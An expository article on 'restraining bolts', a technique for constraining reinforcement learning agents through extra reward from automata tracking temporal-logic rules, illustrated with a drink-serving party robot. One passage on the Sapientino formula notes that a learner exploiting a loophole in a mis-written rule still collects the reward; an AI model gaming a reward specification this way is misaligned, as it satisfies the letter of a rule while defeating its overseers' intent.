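# Restraining bolts for learning agents: constraining behaviour through a second description of the world

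## The fictional device and the research problem named after it

A restraining bolt, in artificial intelligence research, is a set of rules that an outside party attaches to a learning agent to change how it behaves. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi of Sapienza University of Rome developed the idea in 2018 and 2019. They intended it for reinforcement learning agents, which try actions, receive numerical rewards and come to prefer the actions that were rewarded. The bolt gives the agent extra reward for satisfying the rules and a signal that tracks its progress on each one. Unusually, the rules may mention things the agent cannot perceive. For example, a serving robot that cannot tell a child from an adult can still be given a bolt with rules about serving alcohol to children.

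### The device in *Star Wars*

The name comes from *Star Wars*, the film series that began in 1977. Its characters own, sell and use robots called droids, some of which have developed personalities and plans of their own. To keep a droid to the behaviours they want, owners can fit it with a restraining bolt. The Star Wars Databank, the official online encyclopedia, describes the bolt in its entry *Restraining Bolt* as a small cylindrical "device that restricts a droid's actions when connected to its systems". The bolt works with a "caller", a small handheld unit that makes a droid stop what it is doing and report to its master.

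A person can rely on the bolt without having built the droid or knowing much about it. In the first film Luke Skywalker and his uncle, who farm on a desert planet, buy two droids from Jawas, scavengers who repair and resell stray machines. One droid, R2-D2, is on an errand that its new owners know nothing about. The bolt keeps R2-D2 on the farm until the droid tricks Luke into removing it and then leaves. Earlier drafts of the screenplay did not contain this trick, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Script Context*. Bolts also appear in *Return of the Jedi* and in the series *The Clone Wars* and *Star Wars Rebels*.

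*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) takes the Databank's definition as the starting point for its research. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), which summarises that work, quotes the definition again but inserts "agent's" in square brackets after "droid's". The analogy is loose, since the fictional device restricts a droid outright while the research version only changes what earns the agent a reward, but it fits the farmers' situation rather well.

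### An authority, an agent and a missing concept

In the research problem, an authority wants to constrain an agent that it did not build, using concepts that the agent does not have. The authority is whoever writes the rules and decides what the bolt observes, such as an owner, an employer or a regulator.

The Rome group's own example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are. It can move, pick things up and hand them over, and it gets a reward for each delivery. With only this reward, it learns to take one item to any guest by the shortest path. It cannot recognise individual people or remember who has already received what.

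The host then adds a rule that minors must not be served alcoholic drinks. Stating this rule requires representing each guest's identity and age, which the robot does not do.

The host could have the robot rebuilt with cameras and software that estimate age. That requires access to the robot's design, and it has to be repeated for each new rule about something the robot cannot perceive. Alternatively, an engineer could write down how the robot's description of the room relates to the host's, so that a rule about ages becomes a rule about positions and objects. De Giacomo and colleagues call this connecting layer "glue" and observe that classical knowledge representation, the branch of AI that describes the world in explicit logical statements, would require it. The glue is a short list for one party with seated guests, but writing it for a robot in a hospital or on a street could be a research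 project.

They propose leaving out any explicit mapping between the robot's description of the party and the bolt's. The two are linked only because they describe the same party. When the robot hands over a glass, the bolt uses its own sensors to detect who took it and what was in it, then adjusts the reward. After enough attempts, the robot has learned which deliveries are rewarded without ever acquiring the concept of a minor. The next section sets out the two descriptions formally.

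This works in the Rome group's simulation because the guests sit at tables in fixed, known positions, so a location the robot can perceive reliably indicates an age it cannot. If the guests swapped seats at random between deliveries, and nothing else the robot perceived varied with their ages, it could not learn whom to avoid, however much reward it received. De Giacomo and colleagues allowed for such cases in 2019 by claiming that the agent can learn to conform to the rules "as much as possible".

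### From goals to restraints

The idea predates its connection to the restraining bolt. In July 2018 the same four researchers posted *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how an agent could learn to reach goals written in LTLf and LDLf. These are two formal logics for describing sequences of events, which a later section explains. The paper already used two separate representations of the world, one for the agent and one for the goal, for engineering reasons. A designer can work on the agent and the goal independently and reuse either. The robot can do without expensive sensors, and a learner that observes less may have fewer situations to explore.

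The first version did not deal with control by an outsider. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced that idea when they revised the paper and gave it the *Star Wars* name. The goal became a restraining specification, and the second representation now belonged to an authority with its own interests. They also added the party robot. They kept the main theorem and most of the experiments, so what is new about the bolt is largely the question they took the mathematics to answer. In the revised text, they place their work within research on safety guarantees for systems that learn, and compare it with other methods for keeping reinforcement learning agents within limits. They presented it in July 2019 at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning and scheduling, and the summary for AAAI, a large general AI conference, followed in 2020.

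The next substantial development was *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), from TU Wien in Vienna. It adapted the technique to social, ethical and legal norms, chiefly by penalising violations where the original rewarded compliance. In 2025 the same three authors added a ranking of norms in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several separately scored aims at once). *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extended the method to agents that use neural networks. Tulcan's diploma thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), added a variant that permits an agent to break a norm when the human values behind the norm justify it.

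### The reinforcement learning that a bolt relies on

All of these versions act on the agent through its learning process, so it helps to know what that process does with a reward.

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, s, which contains everything it currently observes. For the party robot, this is its own position and the positions of the items and guests. The agent chooses an *action*, a, such as moving one square or handing over a glass. The world then changes to a new state, s′, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*, r.

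The standard model of such a situation is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set S of possible states, a set A of available actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that gives the reward for every step. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

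A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state. To compare policies the agent needs a measure of success over time, and the usual measure is the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received immediately is worth 10, and the same reward three steps later is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The smaller γ is, the more the agent favours immediate rewards over later ones.

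The *value* of a state under a policy is the average G that the agent can expect if it follows the policy from that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. De Giacomo and colleagues note that an MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and always takes the same action there. The agent can therefore act optimally without remembering the past.

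If the agent knew the transition probabilities and the rewards, it could compute an optimal policy without acting. In reinforcement learning it knows only which states and actions exist, and has to find out the rest by trying. *Model-free* methods learn without ever building an explicit model of the world, by estimating how well actions turn out and correcting those estimates with experience. The restraining bolt is used in this model-free setting. The setting suits an authority that hopes to avoid writing down how the robot's world relates to its own, because the learning method doesn't need such a model.

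The best-known model-free method is *Q-learning*, which the Vienna group used in its 2024 paper. (The Rome group's first experiments used a close relative called Sarsa.) The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each combination of state and action. The entry is its current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry, in two stages that Neufeld and colleagues write out separately:

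target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · (target − old Q(s, a))

The "max" is the highest entry among all actions a′ available in the new state. So the target combines the reward the agent has just received with its best current guess about later rewards. The difference between the target and the old entry is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which estimates how wrong the old entry was. The *learning rate* α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects at once. With a high α, the agent learns fast, but a single lucky or unlucky step can distort its estimates.

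Some invented numbers for the party robot show the update at work. The robot stands beside a table with a glass of juice in its gripper, and it hands the glass over. Its table entry for this action in this state is 4. The delivery brings a reward of 10. The robot is now beside the table with an empty gripper, where its entries are 5 for going back to the bar, 2 for waiting and 0 for trying to hand over something it no longer holds. The highest of these is 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5:

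- target = 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5
- TD error = 14.5 − 4 = 10.5
- new entry = 4 + 0.5 × 10.5 = 9.25

Handing over the juice now looks more than twice as good as before. The next time the robot steps up to this table with a glass of juice, the step brings no reward, but its target is 0.9 × 9.25 = 8.325 (provided that 9.25 is the highest entry in the state it steps into), so approaching the table starts to look worthwhile too. Over many episodes, this effect spreads back along the whole route to the bar.

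For this to work, the robot has to keep trying actions that look poor, because it can't correct a wrong estimate for an action it never tries. Commonly, it takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one in, say, a fifth of cases. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps visiting every entry and lowers the learning rate at a suitable pace.

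The worked update also shows how an outsider can change what the robot will come to prefer without opening it up or editing its table. Suppose an authority adds 6 to the reward for this delivery. The target rises to 20.5 and the new entry to 12.25. The update uses only the total reward of 16, regardless of who contributed which part.

But suppose the host also wants every guest to get exactly one drink. The robot beside the table with a glass of juice is in the same state whether or not that guest has already had one, because its state doesn't record past deliveries. Both situations therefore share one entry in the robot's table of values, and that entry settles between the value of a welcome first drink and that of a forbidden second one. Whatever bonus the authority chooses, the robot has no basis for acting differently in the two cases. To enforce a rule like this, the bolt has to give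 the agent some information about what has already happened, as well as a reward.

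## Two descriptions of the same world, kept apart

De Giacomo and colleagues keep the host's description of the party separate from the robot's by defining both as partial readings of the same world state.

### World states, features and fluents

Let W be the set of possible states of the real world. One world state, w, settles everything: where the robot stands, what each glass contains, how old each guest is, and a great deal that nobody will ever measure. A *feature* is a function that takes a world state and returns a single value, such as a number, a colour, or true or false. The robot's distance from the bar is a feature, and so is whether guest 2 is under 18. The values of all d features for one world state form its feature vector:

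f(w) = ⟨f₁(w), f₂(w), …, f_d(w)⟩

Some entries of this vector make up the agent state s. Others determine the truth values of the *fluents*, the true-or-false facts that can appear in the bolt's rules. A configuration ℓ specifies which fluents are currently true, so n fluents allow 2ⁿ configurations. De Giacomo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that s and ℓ share no features.

At the cocktail party, s holds the positions described earlier, plus the robot's heading. The host's full rule is that every guest gets exactly one drink and one snack and no minor gets alcohol, so the bolt observes each guest's identity, age and the items they have received. For a real party, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that the bolt could use a commercial service such as Microsoft's face-recognition software.

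Since s and ℓ are both functions of w, one run of the world produces two parallel sequences:

- world states: w₁, w₂, …, wₙ
- agent states: s₁, s₂, …, sₙ
- fluent configurations: ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ

The robot's original reward for deliveries depends on the agent states and the robot's actions, while the bolt's rules and their rewards depend on the fluent configurations.

An invented example of a small party without snacks shows how the sequences correspond. Guest 1 is an adult at table 1, and guest 2 is a fifteen-year-old at table 2. The robot can fetch beer from shelf A or cola from shelf B, and both shelves are always full of bottles. The bolt has three fluents for each guest: whether the guest is a minor, is receiving a soft drink now, and is receiving an alcoholic drink now. The resulting six fluents have 64 configurations.

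The bolt tracks the rule with an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states. Its current state, q, can here be 0 (nobody served), 1 (only guest 1 served), 2 (only guest 2 served), 3 (both served correctly) or 4 (rule broken). The next section explains how a rule becomes an automaton.

| Moment | Agent state s | Fluents true in ℓ | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot picks up a bottle | at the bar, bottle from shelf A in gripper | guest 2 is a minor | 0 |
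| Robot hands it over | at table 1, gripper empty | guest 2 is a minor; guest 1 is receiving alcohol | 1 |
| Robot picks up another | at the bar, bottle from shelf A in gripper | guest 2 is a minor | 1 |
| Robot hands it over | at table 2, gripper empty | guest 2 is a minor; guest 2 is receiving alcohol | 4 |

When the robot stands at the bar for the second time, s is the same as it was the first time. So is ℓ, since nobody is receiving anything. Only q has changed, from 0 to 1. The robot can use q to tell the two situations apart, which it could not do from its own observations in the one-drink-per-guest example above.

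### What passes between the agent, the bolt and the world

The architecture has two sets of sensors, which De Giacomo and colleagues call feature extractors. One turns w into s for the agent, and the other turns w into ℓ for the bolt.

1. The agent chooses an action a, and the world moves from w to w′.
2. The agent's sensors deliver s′, and the world delivers the agent's original reward, R.
3. The bolt's sensors deliver ℓ′. The bolt uses ℓ′ to move its automaton from q to q′.
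4. The bolt sends the agent q′, plus a reward r if the new automaton state is one in which the rule counts as satisfied.
5. The agent corrects its estimates with the total reward R + r, treating the pair (q′, s′) as its new situation, and chooses again.

With several rules the bolt runs one automaton for each, sends all their states and adds up the rewards.

The agent never receives ℓ in this loop, and it sends nothing directly to the bolt. The bolt receives neither s nor the agent's policy, and an action reaches it only through its effect on the fluents. The bolt doesn't need a model of how the world behaves, because it only evaluates what has already happened and never predicts anything.

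De Giacomo and colleagues do assume that the world behaves regularly enough for such a model to exist. For any current s, ℓ and a, there must be a fixed probability of each next pair:

P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a)

Neither the agent nor the bolt knows these probabilities. The paper calls the assumption "quite loose", since one can add fluents to ℓ until it holds. Suppose guest 1 becomes impatient after ten minutes and starts refusing drinks. The probabilities then depend on how long guest 1 has waited, so one adds fluents that record the wait, even though no rule mentions them. The definition then works, but the robot still can't observe the wait. Whether it can still learn the best policy depends on the theorem two sections below.

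The bolt does need one fact about the agent, the order of magnitude of its original rewards. If the robot receives a reward of 10 for each delivery and only 0.1 from the bolt for a whole evening of correct service, it has almost no reason to follow the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues call the choice of scale an important issue but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

They also assume that the automaton advances correctly, which in practice requires the bolt's sensors to be right. If the face-recognition software classifies a tall fifteen-year-old as an adult, the bolt rewards the robot for serving the beer, and the robot cannot detect the error.

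### Leaving out the glue

For the small party, one statement of the glue might be that guest 2 receives alcohol when the robot releases a bottle from shelf A at table 2. Others would have to cover what happens when a guest changes seats or someone restocks shelf A with cola. Given these statements and a model of what the robot's actions do, a planner could work out a compliant policy before the robot moved. An engineer could also use them to verify a finished policy by *model checking*, which means searching a model of the system for any run that breaks the rule.

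Reinforcement learning replaces planning, so the robot can be trained without the glue, a model of how its actions affect the fluents. The robot learns by trial that delivering a bottle from shelf A to table 2 leads to an automaton state q from which it can earn no more bonus. But De Giacomo and colleagues concede that formally verifying that the best policy satisfies the rules still requires this model.

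They cite Brooks's robotics paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) for the idea that the world itself can serve as the link. Brooks described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He had divided each robot's control system into parallel parts that dealt directly with the world through perception and action and communicated little with one another. An agent and its bolt are similar in that each observes the world separately. But Brooks wanted to do without central representations, whereas a bolt consists of logical formulas about explicitly named facts and communicates with the agent at every step.

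In slides for an October 2018 talk, De Giacomo and colleagues asked what relationship must hold between the agent's features and the bolt's for the agent to learn an optimal policy, and answered "None!" They called this unexpected from the standpoint of knowledge representation, and thought it "speaks loudly" about what reinforcement learning can do compared with reasoning and planning.

The answer is right only when judged against the best policy available to an agent with those observations, and that policy may be poor. If the guests swap seats at random, a seat no longer indicates who is sitting in it. The robot can still obey the rule about alcohol by bringing everyone cola, though the adults lose out. It can't reliably obey the rule of one drink each, since it can't tell who has been served. More generally, according to the slides, the policy is not the one the agent would learn if it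 could observe both sets of features.

Even a strong correlation may not last. Suppose the robot has learned that beer is fine at table 1, and at next week's party a fourteen-year-old sits there. The bolt's rule still applies because it is about minors, but the robot's policy depends on the table, so it will serve the beer. It receives the new q only after the delivery. A statement of the glue would go out of date in the same way, but an engineer could correct it by changing one line, while the robot has to learn again from experience.

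De Giacomo and colleagues train their agents in simulation and assume that the simulator models everything relevant to the task and the rules. A simulated party has to generate both s and ℓ, so whoever programs it must put guest 2 at table 2 and give guest 2 an age. That comes close to writing the glue between the two descriptions. It is still easier than writing axioms, because the program only has to produce the right observations and nobody has to reason with it. The claim that the correlation needs no formalising is strongest when the robot learns in a real room, but there it will serve alcohol to some minors while it learns.

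### What q tells the agent

De Giacomo and colleagues write that sending q "does not give away" the fluent configurations, which remain hidden. In the small party above, this holds at any single moment because q has only five values, too few to distinguish 64 configurations. The bolt also uses the smallest automaton that can track the rule, which merges any two histories if the difference between them doesn't affect what the rule will require later. The robot never receives a guest's name, for instance, unless a rule treats that guest differently. q can also be a bare integer, so the robot may receive a 4 without being told what it means.

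For some rules, though, q reveals the fluents. Suppose the host's rule gives a reward at every step when no minor is in the room. Its automaton needs two states, "a minor is present now" and "no minor is present now", so q is a copy of the fluent.

Over time, the robot can learn a good deal even from the party automaton. Once it has seen that a bottle from shelf A takes q to 4 at table 2 and never at table 1, its table of values effectively records where the minor sits. Anyone who knows the rule and reads the robot's logs could work out the guest's age group. A rule can only influence the robot by making its behaviour depend on such facts, so some trace of them will end up in the policy. An authority therefore shouldn't rely on a bolt to keep sensitive facts from the agent's owner. This isn't a flaw in De Giacomo and colleagues' mathematics, since they weren't proposing a privacy technique.

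The definitions changed on this point between the talk and the published paper. In 2018 the solution was a policy that chose actions from the history of agent states alone, S* → A (the star means "any finite sequence of"). In the published definition it is (Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S)* → A, where Q₁ to Qₘ are the sets of states of the m automata. The published version is better. A robot with a perfect memory of its own movements could work out which tables it had served, but not the age of the person at table 2. The bolt's signals supply that information.

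A later variant gives the learner much more information. In *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a paper De Giacomo co-wrote, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2023) replaced the extra reward with a device that withholds forbidden actions, which a later section compares with the original. They repeat that nobody needs to connect the two sets of features formally, and the authority still writes its rules in its own vocabulary. But the learner's state includes the truth values of all the parts of the rules, and the smallest parts are the fluents themselves, so their robot receives "guest 2 is a minor" as an input.

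### Whether the agent is still a black box

The 2018 slides state that a bolt "cannot rely on the internals of the agent" and that the agent was not built to be controlled by the bolt. The 2019 paper uses the more careful phrase "essentially as a black box". The bolt can ignore how the agent represents the world, so the host doesn't have to know whether the robot stores its position as coordinates or as the name of a table.

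But someone has to alter the agent so that it accepts q. In their 2020 summary, De Giacomo and colleagues describe this as adding one variable, for instance an integer, which "will accommodate any bolt". For a robot that learns with a table of values, this takes little reprogramming but enlarges the table. If the robot distinguishes 1,000 situations and q has 5 values, the table grows to as many as 5,000 rows, and the robot has to gather experience for each row it visits. If the agent is an already trained neural network with a fixed number of inputs, an engineer would have to add an input and train the network further.

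The agent must also still be learning, and the authority must be able to add to its reward. A robot shipped with a frozen policy would receive r and q but would not learn from them. In fiction, an owner attaches the bolt to a finished droid. The research version requires the maker to cooperate by leaving learning switched on and providing inputs for reward and q, but the maker need not hand over the robot's design.

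### Testing the claims of modularity

De Giacomo and colleagues repeat the engineering arguments of their 2018 paper for keeping the descriptions separate. Separating the maker's concerns from the host's works for writing the rules, because the host can mention any fact that the bolt can detect. But De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can't be taught every rule. Whether it can learn a particular rule depends on what its features happen to correlate with, and the host finds out only by training it.

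Experiments give some support for reusing a bolt across agents. In the video game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at rows of bricks, two agents learned to clear the columns from left to right with the same bolt. One agent could only move its paddle sideways, and the other could also shoot. In Sapientino, a children's game played on a grid, the paired robots differed in how they could move. But in both games the paired agents observed the same features and differed only in their actions. To test the central claim that a bolt doesn't depend on how the agent describes the world, an experiment would need to attach one bolt to agents with different sensors. De Giacomo and colleagues remark in a footnote that other state representations also work in Breakout, but they don't give the results there.

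Conversely, one type of agent received a series of different bolts. An agent with the position features from Sapientino learned ten tasks, such as fetching resources and using tools in the right order, in a game modelled on Minecraft. The agent's design and learning algorithm stayed the same across tasks, but the agent had to learn the behaviour for each task separately.

Attaching several bolts at once is harder. Four rules whose automata have five states each can produce up to 625 combinations of q, each of which may require different behaviour in the same place. The rules can also conflict. If the cola runs out, the robot can't both serve every guest a drink and keep beer from the minor, so it will choose whichever option earns more total reward. Because the two descriptions are kept separate, the two authorities can't discover the conflict beforehand unless they compare their rules.

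The robot is simpler without a camera and face-recognition software, but the bolt needs them instead, so the system as a whole is no simpler. The bolt needs them even after training, because the robot's policy takes q as an input. If the bolt's camera fails halfway through the party, q stops changing, and the robot acts as if it had made no deliveries since. Moving the equipment to the bolt can still be worthwhile, because one ceiling camera could supply the bolts of ten cheap robots, and the host would control it.

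### The comparison with reward machines

A closely related technique uses the same mathematical structure for nearly the opposite aim. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note that someone has to program an agent's reward function, and ask why the agent should not see the program. Their *reward machine* is a finite automaton that takes events as input and outputs rewards. In one example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office. The machine stays in its initial state u₀ until the robot picks up coffee, then moves to u₁, and outputs a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration on the way, the episode ends without reward.

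The agent learns over pairs (s, u), just as a restrained agent learns over pairs (s, q). The two techniques differ in where the events come from. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a *labelling function* L, which takes the state before a step, the action and the state after it, and returns the propositions that are true:

L(s, a, s′) = the set of propositions true for this step

These propositions stand for events that "the agent can detect". In the office, they are all facts about which square the robot is on, so anyone who has s′ can compute them.

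For the party, L would have to map "released a bottle from shelf A at table 2" to "guest 2 is receiving alcohol". This entry connects the two descriptions, and *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) similarly calls the labelling function "the link" between the level at which agents learn to act and the level of symbols. If the seats were fixed, an engineer could write the entries and a reward machine could replace the bolt. If the guests move about, the same s, a and s′ can occur with an adult on one occasion and a minor on another, so no function of the robot's observations gives the right label both times. A bolt still evaluates both cases correctly because it computes its fluents from w, though the robot may fail to learn the rule. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still defines the labelling function on states and actions and requires the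 labels to keep enough information to determine the reward.

De Giacomo and colleagues compared their approach with a 2018 paper by Toro Icarte's group. They called modularity the "main, and substantial, difference", because a restrained agent does not have to evaluate the formula itself. Part of that difference is a choice about where the software runs. An engineer could run a reward machine outside the agent and pass on only its state u and the reward, the same two signals the agent would receive from a bolt.

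The agent would learn more slowly. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' method of counterfactual experiences, the learner takes a single step and computes what reward and next machine state would have followed from each of the machine's other states. The robot could use one delivery to table 1 to learn about both a guest who is still waiting and one who has already had a drink. In their experiments, using the machine's structure in this and other ways let agents learn from less experience. The robot needs the machine's transitions and the current label to compute these alternatives, and a bolt withholds both. The bolt could compute the alternatives itself and send them to the robot, but each message would then reveal more about ℓ.

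Both techniques depend on accurate detection. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that their event detectors work perfectly. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many real problems, and that it is unclear which state the machine should enter next when a detector might have failed. A bolt that estimates ages from faces has the same problem. From 2024 onwards, the Vienna group's versions of the bolt returned to a labelling function shared by the agent and the bolt, which gives up part of the separation described here.

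## Writing the authority's rule and tracking it step by step

After every step at the party, the bolt must determine whether the host's rule is satisfied, broken or still open. An English sentence is too imprecise for this, so De Giacomo and colleagues write rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary true-or-false statements with words such as "always" and "until". The standard example is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying programs that run in parallel. Such programs may never stop, so LTL describes infinite sequences. Parties and training episodes do end, so the bolt uses LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences.

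### LTLf and the last step

An LTLf formula describes a trace, which for the bolt is the sequence of fluent configurations ℓ from the start of an episode to its end. The simplest formulas are single propositions, which here are fluents such as "guest 2 is a minor". The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) build larger formulas from these. Temporal operators relate one step to later ones. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines them as follows, for step i of a trace whose last step is n.

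| Operator | Name | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | i comes before n, and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j from i to n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true at some step from i to n |
| □φ | always | φ is true at every step from i to n |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. "Next" and "until" are the only basic temporal operators, since ◇φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and □φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

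Unlike an infinite sequence, a finite one has a last step, where ○φ and ○¬φ are both false for any φ because there is no next step. "It is not the case that a drink comes next" therefore differs from "what comes next is not a drink". De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), also define a *weak next*, ●φ, which is true if there is no next step or if φ is true at the next step. The formula ●false is then true only at the last step, so it can mark the end of the trace.

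Some familiar LTL formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite run, □◇drink ("always, eventually a drink") requires that drinks never stop coming. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it requires only that someone is receiving a drink at the last step. The reversed formula, ◇□drink, is much stronger on infinite runs but means the same thing on finite traces. A formula with a condition, such as □(request → ◇drink), still sensibly requires that every request is met with a drink before the party ends.

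### Two party rules as formulas

De Giacomo and colleagues state the party's rules only in English, so this is one possible translation. For a single guest, let *minor* be true if the guest is underage. Let *alcohol*, *drink* and *snack* be true at a step if the guest is then receiving an alcoholic drink, any drink, or a snack, respectively.

The ban on alcohol for minors is short:

□(minor → ¬alcohol)

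A robot that does nothing all evening satisfies it. "Exactly one drink" takes two conditions, at least one and at most one:

◇drink ∧ □(drink → ●□¬drink)

The part after ∧ requires that once the guest receives a drink, they never receive another. It needs the weak next, ●, because ○ requires a next step to exist, so a drink handed over at the last step would break the rule. The full rule for the guest adds the same two conditions for *snack*, and the rule for a whole party joins the formulas for all the guests with ∧.

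The formula also depends on how the sensors report a handover. If a guest takes two time steps to grasp a glass and *drink* is true at both, the bolt counts two drinks and the robot has broken the rule.

A formula can easily mean something other than what its author intended. De Giacomo and colleagues print part of a formula for the grid game Sapientino, where the robot has to announce visits to at least two of the three cells of a colour. The last condition requires that, for some cell of the colour, every announcement there is followed by one at another cell of the same colour. A cell the robot never visits meets this condition trivially, so the printed fragment comes true after a single announced visit and one further step. The scores they report count two visits per colour, so their software presumably used a different version. A bolt enforces its formula as written, so a learner that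 finds such a loophole gets the reward.

### What LDLf adds

LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, combines LTLf with regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. In them, a semicolon means "followed by", + means "or", and * means "repeated any number of times, including none". The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the pattern ρ and φ is true at its end. The formula [ρ]φ is true if φ is true at the end of every such stretch. LDLf can express every LTLf formula. For example, ◇φ becomes ⟨true*⟩φ.

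Suppose the host wants the lamp to be off when the party ends, as it was at the start, and the bolt can detect only presses of the wall switch. The rule is that the number of presses must be even:

⟨((¬press)*; press; (¬press)*; press)*; (¬press)*⟩end

Here *end* means that the pattern has covered the whole trace. No LTLf formula can replace this one. De Giacomo and Vardi list "the trace has an even number of steps" among the properties that LTLf cannot express. If an LTLf formula could express an even number of presses, replacing *press* with "true" throughout would give an LTLf formula for traces of even length, and no such formula exists. If the bolt also had a light sensor, LTLf would be enough, because the rule would only need to check whether the lamp is off at the last step. So the logic an authority needs depends partly on what it can observe.

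More often LDLf is simply convenient. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a physician who should repeatedly check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), and from time to time upload the records (c), always finishing with an upload. In LDLf this is ⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end, whereas their LTLf version has five separate conditions. Despite LDLf's extra power, deciding whether any trace can satisfy a formula is equally hard in the worst case for both logics. The party rules need only LTLf, which cannot express in general whether the number of servings is odd or even but can easily distinguish one serving from two.

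### From a formula to an automaton

Checking a formula against its definition requires rereading the whole trace after every step. A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) avoids this. It has a finite set Q of states, a starting state, a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and configuration, and a set F of accepting states. Every LTLf or LDLf formula has a DFA that ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula.

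Constructing it means working out, after each step, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. One example is the one-drink formula, ◇drink ∧ □(drink → ●□¬drink).

1. If the first step brings no drink, the same formula still applies from the next step on. The trace cannot acceptably end here, because ◇drink is still outstanding.
2. If a step brings a drink, ◇drink is settled, and what remains is □¬drink. The trace may end here.
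3. If a later step brings another drink, □¬drink is false, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.

Each remaining requirement becomes a state, so this automaton has three. The snack rule's automaton also has three, and running the two side by side gives nine combinations. Five of these contain a failure and can't recover from it, so they merge into a single state, leaving five states for one guest. In this table the robot hands over one item at a time, and "both" is the only accepting state.

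| Current state | No item | A drink | A snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | drink only | snack only |
| drink only | drink only | failed | both |
| snack only | snack only | both | failed |
| both | both | failed | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

Suppose the robot brings a guest some crisps, then a cola, then a second cola, going to the bar before each delivery. The trips don't change the automaton's state, but the deliveries move it from "nothing" to "snack only", then to "both" and finally to "failed". The formula is false at both "snack only" and "failed", but the robot can still satisfy it from "snack only". The automaton's state shows whether that is still possible, which the formula's truth value alone does not.

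Formulas with "or" are harder, because a trace can leave several ways of satisfying them open at once. Brafman and colleagues first build a *nondeterministic* automaton, or NFA, which may have several possible next states for the same input and accepts a trace if any possible path ends in an accepting state. Each NFA state is a set of subformulas, all of which the rest of the trace must satisfy. They then convert the NFA into a DFA whose states are sets of NFA states, so that one DFA state records every path still open. Finally, a standard procedure merges equivalent states to produce the smallest possible DFA, which is unique apart from the names of its states.

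### How large the automaton gets

Each guest can be in any of four non-failed states, so the automaton for two guests needs 4 × 4 = 16 non-failed states. If a mistake with either guest breaks the whole rule, it needs only one failed state, for a total of 17. The automaton for three guests needs 64 non-failed states. For ten guests it needs 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, although the formula is only ten times as long as the formula for one.

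Splitting the rule into separate automata helps the bolt more than the learner. Ten automata with five states each take little memory, but a robot that learns with a table still has to deal with up to 5¹⁰ combinations of those states, or nearly ten million. De Giacomo and colleagues trained their party robot with two guests.

In theory, the DFA can be far larger than the party's. Both stages of the conversion can cause exponential growth, so its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Very roughly, a formula with five subformulas could lead to 2⁵ = 32 NFA states, and since each DFA state is a set of NFA states, there could be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, DFA states. Brafman and colleagues report that in most cases the size is "actually manageable", citing experiments from 2005. That seems right for rules like the party's, where the number of guests is more likely to cause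 trouble than the logic. De Giacomo and colleagues use the worst case to argue for automating the conversion, since nobody could reliably work out the states by hand except for very simple rules.

A program can also compute the automaton's current state from the previous state and the latest configuration, without building the whole automaton. This saves memory but may produce more states than necessary. The robot could then receive different values of q for two histories that call for the same behaviour, and it would have to learn that behaviour separately for each value.

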